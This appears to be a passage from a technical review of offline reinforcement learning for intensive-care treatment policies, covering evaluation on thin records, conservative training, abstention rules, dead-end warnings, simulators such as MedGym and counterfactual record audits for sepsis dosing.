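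For importance sampling, the analyst can more directly suppose that every weight is wrong by up to some factor and calculate the worst result. In the invented crisis group, four of the six matching patients survived. If each weight could be twice or half its stated size, the estimated survival could be anywhere from 33% to 89%. A twofold error at each of three decisions would multiply to a factor of eight and widen the range to 3–99%. The analyst can also find the smallest error that would change the conclusion. Here, a factor of 1.4 would lower the estimate to the 50% survival seen under the clinicians.

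### Finding the patients behind an estimate

Formulas can't reveal a plan to limit treatment, but a clinician who reads the right patient's notes often can. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to choose which records to read. They remove one recorded step $j$, recalculate the policy's value, and measure the relative change:

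$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}.$$

In its experiments, "Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions" (Gottesman et al., 2020) flags steps in the patient records whose removal would change the estimated value of the policy by more than 5%. If there are none, the estimate is at least stable. If there are some, an expert judges whether each shows a typical response to treatment. No expert is needed if a flagged step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment, because the records then can't support an evaluation.

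They tested this on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using 346 from MIMIC-III for the evaluation and a reward based on the next mean arterial pressure (MAP). Of 6,863 recorded steps, six were influential. One of them, with an influence of 29%, began with a sharp, untreated fall in MAP. The patient was alert, her urine output was normal, and her blood pressure was stable before and after. An intensive-care doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. At another influential step, a patient deteriorated but appeared to receive treatment only in the next time window, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected the two records, neither step was influential.

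One blood pressure reading could matter a great deal, even in a set of 346 patients. But correcting it, like applying the data filters described earlier, could remove a real crisis from the data. The doctor should therefore decide whether a record is faulty before learning whether the change would help or hurt the policy.

A simulation of cancer treatment gave a rough idea of how well the flags work. With plenty of data, the method flagged nothing, and the estimate was within 1% of the truth. With too little data, it found an influential dead end, and the error was 38%. In two other cases, it flagged steps for review. The error was 8% when those steps were typical of the simulated patients and 23% when they were outliers.

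Low influence is weaker evidence than high influence, because removing one of two nearly identical patients can change the estimate little even when removing both would change it a lot. Different estimators also depend on different patients, so the search has to be repeated for each estimator. Most importantly, the search must use the estimate for the critical state, because a search based on the average over all admissions may never flag a crisis patient. If the crisis estimate depends on six patients, two of whom died, all six are influential. Removing one of the patients who died raises the estimated survival from 67% to 80%, and removing a survivor lowers it to 60%.

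*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) extends the previous section's comparison with typical cases to estimated outcomes. Its model of the doctors' behaviour uses ten such cases, called prototypes, and predicts any other patient's treatment from the two prototypes that patient most resembles. The analyst can then divide a policy's estimated value among the prototypes at each time step.

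They applied this to a copy of the AI Clinician and to the policy of giving no drugs, both of which again scored above the doctors under weighted importance sampling. At the first step, only three prototypes, all relatively healthy patients, contributed to the estimates. For two of the ten prototypes, the AI Clinician recommended moderate fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, a combination that doctors never gave to such patients.

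A clinician can grasp this kind of explanation quickly, but it comes with some loss of accuracy. The prototype model predicted the doctors' treatment correctly 57% of the time, compared with 62% for a comparable neural network. In a sepsis simulator, where the true value of a policy is known, a simpler prototype model's estimates were off by an average of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to +1. An ordinary neural network did little better, with an average error of 0.40, or about 20 percentage points of survival. Those estimates covered all simulated patients over courses of 15 steps, not just the rare ones in crisis.

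## What to do where the records are too thin

In the invented group of 60 crisis patients, only six received the vasopressor dose that the policy recommends, which is too few to tell whether the recommendation is good. More records would be the best remedy, but a hospital may wait years for enough crises. Until then, the developers can limit the policy to treatments that doctors often gave, train it to avoid whatever the records seldom contain, or use the data only to warn against dangerous treatments. They can also have the system abstain, leaving the decision to the clinician. Each of these options gives up some possible benefit and needs its own test.

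### Limiting the policy to common treatments

The simplest limit is a threshold. In state $s$, the policy may choose only from

$$A(s)=\{a:\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\ge\tau\},$$

the treatments that doctors gave there with an estimated probability of at least τ. From these it picks the one with the highest estimated return. With τ at 0.05, the highest vasopressor level remains available in the invented crisis, because doctors gave it 10% of the time. With τ at 0.15, it drops out.

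A percentage alone is a poor measure of evidence, because 5% of 6,000 patients is 300 people but 5% of 60 is three. The rule should therefore also require a minimum number of distinct patients. If no treatment meets both conditions, the system has to abstain from recommending one.

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) control more directly how close a policy stays to current practice. They fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the patient, to predict what doctors will do. Each leaf, or end point of the tree, groups patients whom doctors tended to treat alike. The policy keeps only the $k$ most common treatments in the leaf and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If doctors chose the two most common treatments with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, then $k=2$ gives 0.71 and 0.29. A second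 version picks whichever of the $k$ treatments had the best average outcome in the leaf.

They tested both versions on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using the first 24 hours after onset and repeating the work on 50 random splits of the data. The values come from weighted importance sampling, with +100 for survival and −100 for death:

| Policy | Average value | Middle half of the 50 results | Effective sample size |
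|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.6 | 70.7 to 72.2 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 66.8 to 82.9 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 73.7 to 76.6 | 629 |
| Best outcome among those three | 85.3 | 68.5 to 95.5 | 7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 76.3 to 88.2 | 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 59.7 to 99.6 | 2 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value, so high values with very small effective sample sizes are unreliable here. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that rules out treatments doctors were unlikely to choose, has an effective sample size of only 19. Restricting each decision in this way therefore doesn't guarantee enough evidence about a whole course of treatment.

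The policy using the three most common treatments has much better support. Its 3.5-point advantage corresponds to about 1.8 percentage points of survival, which is at least believable. But the policy gives no weight to patients who received uncommon treatments. Some of them were probably unusual in ways that were not recorded, and leaving them out could raise the score even if the policy helped nobody.

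A clinician can read the questions leading to a leaf, which makes the tree easy to check. For each hazard scenario, the validator should find the leaf where that scenario's patients end up and see which other patients are in it, because a leaf, like a cluster, can mix patients who need different treatment.

Common treatments can also be the wrong ones. In Festor and colleagues' data, clinicians left a MAP below 55 essentially untreated more than half the time. Some of them surely had good reasons, but a policy limited to common treatments could recommend the same inaction for every such patient. Developers should therefore repeat the hazard counts after adding any such limit.

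### A policy that seldom departs from practice

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined a limit of this kind with abstention. Its policy decides once a day whether a patient should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed salt and water and can reduce fluid in the lungs. The data covered 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed oxygen, and the team tested the policy on the 6,805 stays from 2019.

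The policy sorts patients into 60 states. In 36 of them it leaves the decision to the doctors, and in 22 it recommends what most doctors did. In the other two it always recommends a diuretic, which doctors gave only about a third of the time. Even there, each match multiplies a patient's weight by only about three, so the effective sample size stayed high, at 3,168.

The estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the 95% interval for the reduction just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two unusual states, the estimated rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. That comparison is less reliable because earlier treatment can affect whether a patient reaches those states. When the team removed the abstentions, every candidate policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data.

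This abstention rule would not protect a patient in crisis. The policy leaves a decision to doctors when it estimates that neither choice would much affect survival. In a crisis the choice of treatment matters a great deal, so the policy would still make the decision. The states were also all fairly common, each covering about 1.7% of the recorded days, so a crisis affecting 1% of patients could easily go undetected within one of them. A team that copies this design for sepsis would need a separate rule for thin evidence.

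### Pessimistic training

Instead of forbidding rare treatments, developers can lower their estimated returns during training. Conservative Q-learning, the best-known method, adds a penalty to the ordinary regression error at each recorded step:

$$\beta\left[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right].$$

Here $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the treatment the patient received, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term depends mostly on the highest estimates in that state, even if they are for treatments nobody received.

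Suppose there are two doses. Doctors gave the moderate one, which has an estimated return of 1, and never gave the high one, which has an estimated return of 3. The penalty, before multiplying by β, is ln(e¹ + e³) − 1, or 2.13. If training lowers the high dose's estimate to 0, the penalty falls to 0.31. Recorded outcomes keep the moderate dose's estimate near 1, but the records contain no outcomes for the high dose that would keep its estimate from falling.

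This penalty corrects the tendency, described earlier, to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients because nobody had tried it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found the same bias against aggressive treatment in its policies. But the penalty also falls on rare treatments that work. Across all the patients in a state, the downward push on a treatment equals its share of the sum in the formula minus the share of patients who received it. If a high dose accounts for 60% of the sum but only 10% of patients received it, the push is 0.5, whether the dose is dangerous or better than usual care.

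The method also does nothing about unfamiliar states, because it applies the penalty only in states that appear in the records. A policy can reach other states through a series of individually common choices. For example, if doctors give very little fluid at 30% of decisions, independently each time, they would do so six times in a row for only about one patient in 1,400. A policy that does this routinely may take patients into conditions that the records hardly contain.

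*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* measures how far each recorded pairing of state and treatment lies from its ten nearest neighbours and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the distance is large. It calculates penalties only for recorded pairings, so it can reduce the reward for unusual crises that really happened but does not directly penalise treatments nobody tried. The paper reports that its policy matched clinicians in 86% of final decisions, compared with 75% without the penalty. But final decisions include those made in the last hours of dying patients, where agreement may mean the policy copied the withdrawal of treatment.

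### Guarding against unfamiliar states

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* limits states and treatments together. Its "guardian" estimates how common each pairing of state and treatment is in the records and marks those below a chosen density as unfamiliar. If $g(s,a)$ is 1 for an unfamiliar pairing and 0 otherwise, training must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h\gamma^h g(s_h,a_h)\right]\le \bar c.$$

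The discounted total of unfamiliar pairings under the policy must therefore average no more than a fixed limit, $\bar c$. Training also uses the limits on oxygen saturation and urine output described earlier.

The team tested the guardian with several learning methods on 18,923 stays from MIMIC-III. The reward is higher when a patient's organs are working better:

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Average total reward | Estimated mortality |
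|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 73 | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 93 | 4.9% |
| The same, with the guardian | 91% | 110 | 5.5% |
| Model-based policy with safety limits | under 0.01% | 8 | none given |
| The same, with the guardian | 55% | 111 | 1.4% |

The guardian clearly matters for the model-based policy, which learns by treating simulated patients. Without the guardian, that policy drifted into treatments unlike any that doctors gave. For conservative Q-learning, the guardian raised the reward but didn't lower the estimated mortality.

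The headline result, a 78% fall in mortality, is much weaker evidence. The deaths occurred among simulated patients, whose next states came from similar recorded cases. The model-based policies were trained on the same kind of nearest-neighbour model, so they could have learned to score well by exploiting its errors.

A guardian also works only during training. If a patient arrives in an unfamiliar state, the finished policy still recommends a dose. Because real crises are rare, the density threshold may class most of them as unfamiliar. Training would then discourage the policy from causing crises, which is useful, but would give it little basis for treating one. The validator should run the guardian on the recorded crises and report how many fall outside the familiar region.

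Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, applied a similar idea to patients with failing hearts. A small pump supports the heart, and clinicians lower its level in steps as the patient recovers. The researchers had records from 379 patients. They changed the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\left[\tau-\ln p(s,a)\right],$$

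where $p(s,a)$ is the estimated density of the pairing in the records, τ is here a density threshold and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Pairings below the threshold lose reward, and those above it gain some.

Other methods penalise any prediction that varies a lot, even when it varies because the disease itself is unpredictable. Using density is meant to avoid this, and a test on artificial data supports the choice. Adding noise to the training data reduced the reward of a policy trained by one of the other methods by 10.6%, but reduced the reward of the policy trained using density by less than 0.1%.

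On the real records, Tumay and colleagues' policy had a physiological reward of 0.687, compared with 0.557 for the clinicians' choices and 0.530 for the best competing method. It also made far fewer abrupt changes in pump level than the clinicians. These results come from six-hour simulations in a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict how patients respond. The team rejected importance sampling because the weights would be unreliable where data are sparse. But their records are sparsest for unstable patients at low pump levels, where weaning is most dangerous, so the digital twin also had little training data there. Intensive-care doctors had not yet reviewed the clinical scores.

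### Using the data only to warn

Finding the best of 25 treatments takes more evidence than recognising a very bad one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) therefore looks for *dead ends* instead of recommending doses. A dead end is a state from which a patient will die whatever the treatment.

The method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value $Q_D(s,a)$ is minus the probability of death after treatment $a$ in state $s$, assuming the best possible treatment from then on. A value of −0.8 therefore means that at least 80% of such patients will die, however well they are treated later. A second function, $Q_R$, uses a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check on the first.

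The *security condition* then limits how often a policy may choose each treatment:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a).$$

The condition allows a policy to choose a treatment with a value of −0.8 with a probability of up to 0.2. This is a weak safeguard, because a doctor would never want that treatment if another carried only a 30% risk of death. In a true dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, which no policy can satisfy, so the condition is useful only before a patient gets there.

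Fatemi and colleagues trained the two functions on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,660 who survived and 282 who died. They raised a red flag when the median values across all treatments reached −0.25 for death and 0.75 for recovery. A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of those who died and 0.5% of survivors, or about 92 and 13 patients. Most patients with a flag that long therefore died, but two thirds of all those who died never had one lasting more than eight hours.

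The threshold of −0.25 is far from indicating certain death, and the team warns against reading a red flag as proof of a dead end or a reason to deny treatment. Clinicians' notes for some flagged patients mention a move to comfort care. The team takes this as confirmation that dead ends exist, but it could also mean that the method detects patients whose doctors are about to limit treatment.

Thin records also make warnings less reliable, because the same bias against aggressive treatment can make a necessary high dose look dangerous and an untried treatment look safe. A validator should list the treatments that the method flags in each hazard scenario and ask clinicians whether any of them are necessary. Fatemi and colleagues had not yet done such a review or tested the method at another hospital.

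Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to give earlier warnings by estimating the whole distribution of outcomes and replacing the mean with the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst cases. They also added the penalty from conservative Q-learning. In 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, warnings came about ten hours earlier on average. The area under the curve, the chance that the method rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor, rose from 0.66 to 0.79.

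The focus on worst cases probably explains little of that improvement, because it adds almost nothing when the only outcomes are survival and death. With perfect estimates, it would be equivalent to lowering the alarm threshold. The gain more likely comes from better-fitted estimates, and adding the conservative penalty alone to the older method raised the area to 0.77. Flags also came earlier for survivors, as expected from a more sensitive alarm. The developers must still decide how many false warnings to accept in exchange for earlier true ones.

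### Deciding when to abstain

A system can abstain whenever a patient meets a written condition, such as a MAP below 55, or whenever a coverage measure falls below a limit. A more elaborate rule asks whether the clinician would do better. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that earlier rules of this kind considered only the immediate result, although a late handover can cause harm that nobody can reverse. Their rule compares handing over now with waiting one more step. It hands over if

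$$P\left(V_{\text{wait}}<V_{\text{now}}-c\right)>\tau.$$

Both values take later handovers into account. The cost $c$ represents the clinician's time, and Joshi and colleagues suggest setting it lower for critical care than for chronic illness. They estimate the probability by drawing many plausible models of the disease from the data and counting how often the value of handing over now is higher by more than $c$.

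When records are thin, this rule can dangerously leave the policy in charge. In an unfamiliar state the models disagree, and handing over now might be better by the required margin in only 45 of 100. With τ at 0.5, the policy would then keep control because nobody knows which choice is better. In critical states, the default should be to hand over. With τ at 0.05, the policy keeps control only if at least 95 of the 100 models show no worthwhile gain from handing over.

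Abstention also makes a policy look more beneficial overall than it is. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) describes an antibiotic policy that can leave the choice to the doctor. When the policy abstained in 85% of cases instead of 45%, the reduction in inappropriate prescriptions among the cases it decided grew from 2.0% to 3.1%. If these are percentage points, the reduction over all patients shrank from 1.1 points (0.55 × 2.0) to about 0.5 (0.15 × 3.1). Developers should report the reduction both among decided cases and over all patients, along with how often the system abstains.

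### Missed crises, false alarms and late handovers

An analyst can replay an abstention rule on old records without estimating what would have happened under the policy. Suppose that an invented test set has 6,000 patients, 60 of them with a crisis, and that the rule gives these results:

| Patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Crisis, handover in time | 48 |
| Crisis, handover late | 6 |
| Crisis, no handover | 6 |
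| No crisis, false alarm | 297 |
| No crisis, policy continues | 5,643 |

The rule misses 10% of crises and gives a false alarm for 5% of other patients. Only 54 of the 351 handovers (15%) involve a crisis. Lee, Tang and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often without good reason.

Evaluators need to measure the false-alarm rate per patient as well as per decision. A rule that fires wrongly at 1% of hourly checks would give 52% of patients at least one false alarm over 72 hours if the errors were independent.

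To compare the errors, suppose that the policy raises the death rate in a crisis from 50% to 80% and lowers it for other patients from 20% to 19%, as in the earlier example. The six missed crises then cause 1.8 extra deaths. If a late handover raises the risk of death from 50% to 65%, the six late handovers cause another 0.9. The false alarms return 297 patients to ordinary care, which causes about three extra deaths, slightly more than the other two errors combined.

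That result would favour a less sensitive rule, but it depends on the policy's one-point benefit for ordinary patients, which a test set of this size can't establish. If the benefit is not real, false alarms take up staff time and attention but cause no deaths, and missed crises matter far more. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to set the rule as if the benefit were zero and accept as many false alarms as the staff can handle.

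The missed-crisis rate is uncertain too, because six misses in 60 could reflect a true rate from about 5% to 20%. These figures will be too favourable unless the analyst chooses the thresholds using data from other patients.

Checking when a rule would fire requires the most finely timed records available. The invented patient whose pressure collapsed at 10:00 had a MAP below 55 from 10:03. A rule that waits for five minutes of low pressure would fire at 10:08, when her nurse was already raising the dose. A rule that fires at the first reading below 65 would fire at 10:01, but also during many harmless dips. The useful measure is the time from the start of the crisis until a clinician has taken charge, including the time they need to arrive and understand the situation.

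Old records can't show how a handover from the policy to a clinician would go, because clinicians were already in charge. They also contain only crises that arose under clinicians' care, so the handover rule may behave differently in crises that the policy causes. If a system controls an infusion pump directly, its developers must specify what the pump does during the handover. Stopping norepinephrine could be fatal, so holding the current dose is usually the better default.

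### Silence when help is most needed

A junior doctor alone at night with a patient whose MAP is 43 needs advice more than a specialist with a stable patient does, but a system that abstains gives the junior doctor none. Clinicians also make mistakes in crises, and a policy based on thin evidence might still do better than a tired clinician with little experience.

A recommendation based on few records might be right, but nobody can tell from the records. The doctor can't tell either, because a dose on a screen looks the same whether 600 patients support it or six. If the dose is wrong, a patient on vasopressors may have only minutes before the harm becomes serious. The case for withholding a recommendation is therefore strongest where a wrong dose acts quickly and a competent clinician is close by. It is weaker where the realistic alternative is no care, though a simple protocol written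 by experts would usually be better there than an untested recommendation.

When a system withholds a dose, it can still sound an alarm, show which condition made it stop, and display the recent blood pressure trend and the guideline's first steps. It can also list the treatments that doctors most often gave in similar states, with the number of patients who received each. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* already does something similar by presenting several options with a level of confidence and marking those that the records seldom contain. Such a display is a form of advice, so it needs testing with the staff who would use it.

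The objection does limit what developers may claim. A policy that abstains in every crisis has not been shown to help in one, and a hospital that adopts it still needs as many experienced staff on hand for emergencies as before.

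## Testing on simulated patients and altered records

Hospital records contain few crises, but in software a tester can create as many as she likes and let the policy treat them. She can use a simulator built from the equations of physiology or one learned from hospital records. She can also change the numbers in a real patient's record and see how the recommended dose responds. These tests support different conclusions:

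| Test | Source of the patient's response | Conclusion if the policy passes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological simulator | Equations for the heart, vessels and drugs | The policy can control a patient who responds as the equations predict | Real patients may respond differently |
| Learned simulator | Patterns in recorded care | The policy does well if those patterns are correct | The simulator has the same gaps as the records |
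| Edited record | None, because the test stops at the recommendation | The recommended dose moves in the direction experts expect | The dose may be too small or may not help |

### Simulators built from physiology

MAP is roughly the heart's output multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels, and a vasopressor raises that resistance. If a tester cuts a simulated patient's resistance by 40% when her MAP is 72, the pressure falls to about 43 unless her heart compensates. The calculation doesn't depend on how many recorded patients had such a fall. The tester can also vary the simulator's parameters to represent different types of patients, as several studies reviewed in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* did.

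Engineers use such simulators to test devices that measure blood pressure and automatically adjust a vasopressor pump. *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a test by Rinehart and coworkers on 250 simulated cases, with a target MAP of 70 ± 5. The device kept MAP in this range 99.5% of the time in stable conditions and 88.6% of the time in unstable conditions, although the average MAP barely changed, from 70.3 to 70.5.

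The tester should simulate faulty equipment as well as sick patients. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that have disrupted these systems, including pressure cuffs that miss a fall between readings, finger sensors that lose accuracy when blood vessels tighten, and commands that never reach the pump. In one trial, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients because monitoring failed, mostly when patients shivered. When designers of another system added a rule that reacted to the pressure trend, the typical control error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, probably because the rule was reacting to noise.

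For a sepsis policy, the tester could freeze the displayed MAP at 72 while the true pressure falls to 43, then measure how long the policy leaves the dose unchanged. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) tests automatic insulin pumps in a similar way, using a simulated patient and simulated versions of adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) compares ten controller configurations for patients losing blood, with physical equipment in the test loop.

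Simulators of this kind mostly predict blood pressure over minutes or hours. They don't predict whether antibiotics will clear an infection or whether the patient will be alive after 90 days. A sepsis policy that passes the test can restore the simulated patient's blood pressure, but the test provides no evidence about survival. Equations for blood loss may also be wrong for sepsis, where the main problem is often relaxed blood vessels.

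### Simulators learned from records

A learned simulator estimates from records how patients move between states after each treatment. The 716-state benchmark that Gross analysed is one example. Such a simulator can include variables for which nobody has good equations, but it has the same gaps as the records used to build it. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, note that sepsis records lack severe cases left untreated. A simulator fitted to those records can't reveal the harm of withholding treatment. If it wrongly predicts that untreated patients recover, a policy that withholds treatment will score well on it. Testing on patients left out of the fitting won't expose the error, because their doctors treated them too.

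Oberst and Sontag (2019) demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, using a small simulation in which they knew the truth. Their simulated sepsis patients had four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and could receive antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation. A patient went home once all four signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and died if at least three were abnormal at once. One patient in five had diabetes, which made glucose fluctuate more. A simulated doctor who could see every variable treated 1,000 patients, following the best possible policy but choosing at random 5% of the time.

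The researchers then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, learned a model of the disease from what remained, and computed the best policy for that model. As a precaution, they made any treatment the doctor had never given in a state fatal in the model, so the policy never chose one. The policy scored higher than the doctor under both weighted importance sampling and the learned model, but it did much worse than the doctor on 1,000 new patients in the original simulator. The precaution against untried treatments did not correct for the glucose and diabetes data missing from the records.

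To find out why the estimates were wrong, Oberst and Sontag asked what would have happened to individual patients under the policy. Their method gives a patient the same luck under both treatments. It assumes that her next state is

$$S'=\arg\max_j\left[\ln P(j\mid s,a)+g_j\right],$$

where $P(j\mid s,a)$ is the model's probability of next state $j$ after treatment $a$ in state $s$, and $g_j$ is a random number for that next state. The numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each state occur with the right probability. The analyst draws random numbers that are consistent with what really happened, keeps them fixed and changes the treatment.

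Suppose the risk of death is 20% under the doctor's treatment and 30% under the policy's. Under this method, every patient who died under the doctor would also have died under the policy. One in eight of the survivors would have died too, which accounts for the extra ten percentage points (0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1).

The researchers drew five alternative histories for each of the 1,000 patients. They looked at the 10% who had died but who, according to the model, would most likely have gone home under the policy. The policy would have stopped treatment for one of these patients, and all five of her alternative histories ended in discharge, but her full record showed dangerously low glucose at several steps. The model had no glucose readings, and glucose problems were fairly rare, so it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops once the other three signs are normal.

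On average, the alternative histories were as optimistic as the learned model, so they don't correct a bad estimate. They are useful for choosing which patients' notes a clinician should read, but the review only helps if the clinician has information the model lacked. If nobody had measured this patient's glucose, the clinician might have learned nothing from her notes. Data can't confirm the histories either, because other rules for carrying over a patient's luck into an alternative history fit the same records and give different answers.

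*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) used a version of this sepsis simulator as one of four test environments, adding noise, missing data and differences in drug response. Common learning methods performed inconsistently as these conditions varied. A policy should therefore be tested on many versions of a simulator, including some that its developers have not seen.

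### MedGym and the few patients who bear most of the harm

Some simulators combine equations with patient records. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate simulator to each patient. Each simulator starts with simplified equations, in which fluid lowers lactate, for example, and a neural network learns how the patient's record differs from them. The main version uses sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and runs for 96 hours. A policy makes up to 20 decisions, either every 4.8 hours or at times it selects. The researchers built 770 simulators and kept 70 for testing policies trained on other patients.

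Each simulator is fitted to one patient's record, which shows the response to only one course of treatment. The simulated response to any other course depends on the equations and the network's extrapolation, so a good match to the record doesn't show that the simulator can predict how a new policy would affect the patient.

MedGym's safety measures cover the whole simulated course, because readings taken only at decision times could miss harm between them. They are the percentage of time with lactate below 4 mmol/L, the number of hours at or above 4, the peak, and the excess exposure:

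$$\int_0^T\max\left(\text{Lac}(t)-4,\;0\right)dt.$$

A patient whose lactate stays at 6 for ten hours has an excess exposure of 2 × 10 = 20 mmol·h/L.

Most of the 70 test patients had no excess exposure, and a few who began with high lactate dominated the results. For one policy trained on the whole population, the mean exposure was 31.9 and the standard deviation was 150.2. Exposure cannot be negative, so these values cannot follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation are about what they would be if three of the 70 patients had equal exposure and the other 67 had none. The same policy had an average peak lactate of only 2.8, well within the limit of 4.

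Mean exposure is a poor way to compare policies because one patient can change it so much. With one learning method, the mean was 31.7 for a policy trained on groups of similar patients and 16.2 for a policy trained on everyone, but one patient with a lactate of about 15 throughout the 96 hours could account for the whole difference. It would be better to report how many patients had any excess exposure and to compare each patient's exposure under both policies. Patients who start above the limit need a separate row, because even a perfect policy can't prevent their initial exposure.

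MedGym also has a version for acute low blood pressure, with a target MAP of 65 to 80. Under one policy trained on the whole population, the ten test patients had an average MAP of 78, within the target range, but their MAP was at least 65 for only 53% of the time. Very high pressures in some patients offset low pressures in others in the average. The best policy kept MAP at 65 or higher for 96% of the time, but the researchers had trained it on the simulators of the same patients they used to test it. They treat such results as an upper limit on what personalised treatment could achieve. This version is also further removed from real patients, because it uses synthetic records that another program generated from MIMIC-III.

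Wang and colleagues recommend using MedGym as a stress test and warn against treating it as an exact model of a disease. Even as a stress test, the sepsis version can't represent the shortest crises, because its decisions are normally at least half an hour apart. The 20-minute collapse described earlier could begin and end between two decisions.

### Changing one number in a real record

Testers who don't trust any simulator can instead edit a patient's record and examine only the model's recommendation. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, presented in November 2026, calls this a Counterfactual Clinical Audit and applies it to two models trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT imitates clinicians and takes the patient's earlier doses into account. HCT-RL does not see earlier doses and learns partly by conservative Q-learning.

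MedDT did better than HCT-RL on the usual measures but worse in the audit. Its error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its value under fitted Q-evaluation was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

For the main test, the researchers set lactate to each of 15 levels, keeping it constant over a 24-hour window and leaving the rest of the record unchanged. As lactate rose, HCT-RL steadily increased treatment, by about 10% in all. MedDT reduced it by about 15%, then partly reversed the cut at the highest levels. The paper describes MedDT's cut as a reduction in vasopressors, but the test combined vasopressor and fluid into one score, so it can't show which of them fell.

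A second test measured only vasopressor doses. The researchers lowered MAP in the records, once by itself and once while raising heart rate and lactate, as happens when a patient's circulation is failing. HCT-RL raised the dose more steeply in the combined case. MedDT's doses hardly differed between the two cases in MIMIC-III, and in MIMIC-IV they were lower for the patients with the additional signs of shock.

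The researchers also added random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, reasoning that it should have little effect on these treatments. MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's in MIMIC-III and about 20 times as much in MIMIC-IV. This test is less convincing because a doctor might reasonably give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### Toxic mimicry

The paper attributes MedDT's behaviour to what it calls *toxic mimicry*, the copying of harmful patterns in recorded care. The main suspect is the unlabelled withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. An invented example shows how this could reverse the relationship between lactate and dose:

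| Lactate | Patients in active treatment | Their average dose (µg/kg/min) | Patients in comfort care, with no vasopressor | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | 0.35 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.30 |

Doctors who are still trying to save the patient give more vasopressor at the higher lactate, but a model that predicts the average dose recommends less, because more of the patients at that lactate are in comfort care.

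Real records contain a similar pattern. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that clinicians gave vasopressors only about 40% of the time to patients who later died, and that use fell rapidly in the last ten hours. The data did not include families' decisions to stop treatment. The team's policy, whose main reward was for survival, consistently recommended vasopressors near death. Without that information about families' decisions, a policy that imitates clinicians may undertreat patients whom doctors could save, while one rewarded for survival may recommend treatment that a family has already declined.

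Toxic mimicry is a plausible explanation for MedDT's results, but the audit doesn't prove it. Without labels for comfort care, the researchers could only infer the cause. The two models also differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. For a more direct test, clinicians could identify comfort-care patients from their notes. The developers could then remove the periods of comfort care, retrain MedDT and see whether it still reduced treatment as lactate rose.

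### What an edited record can't show

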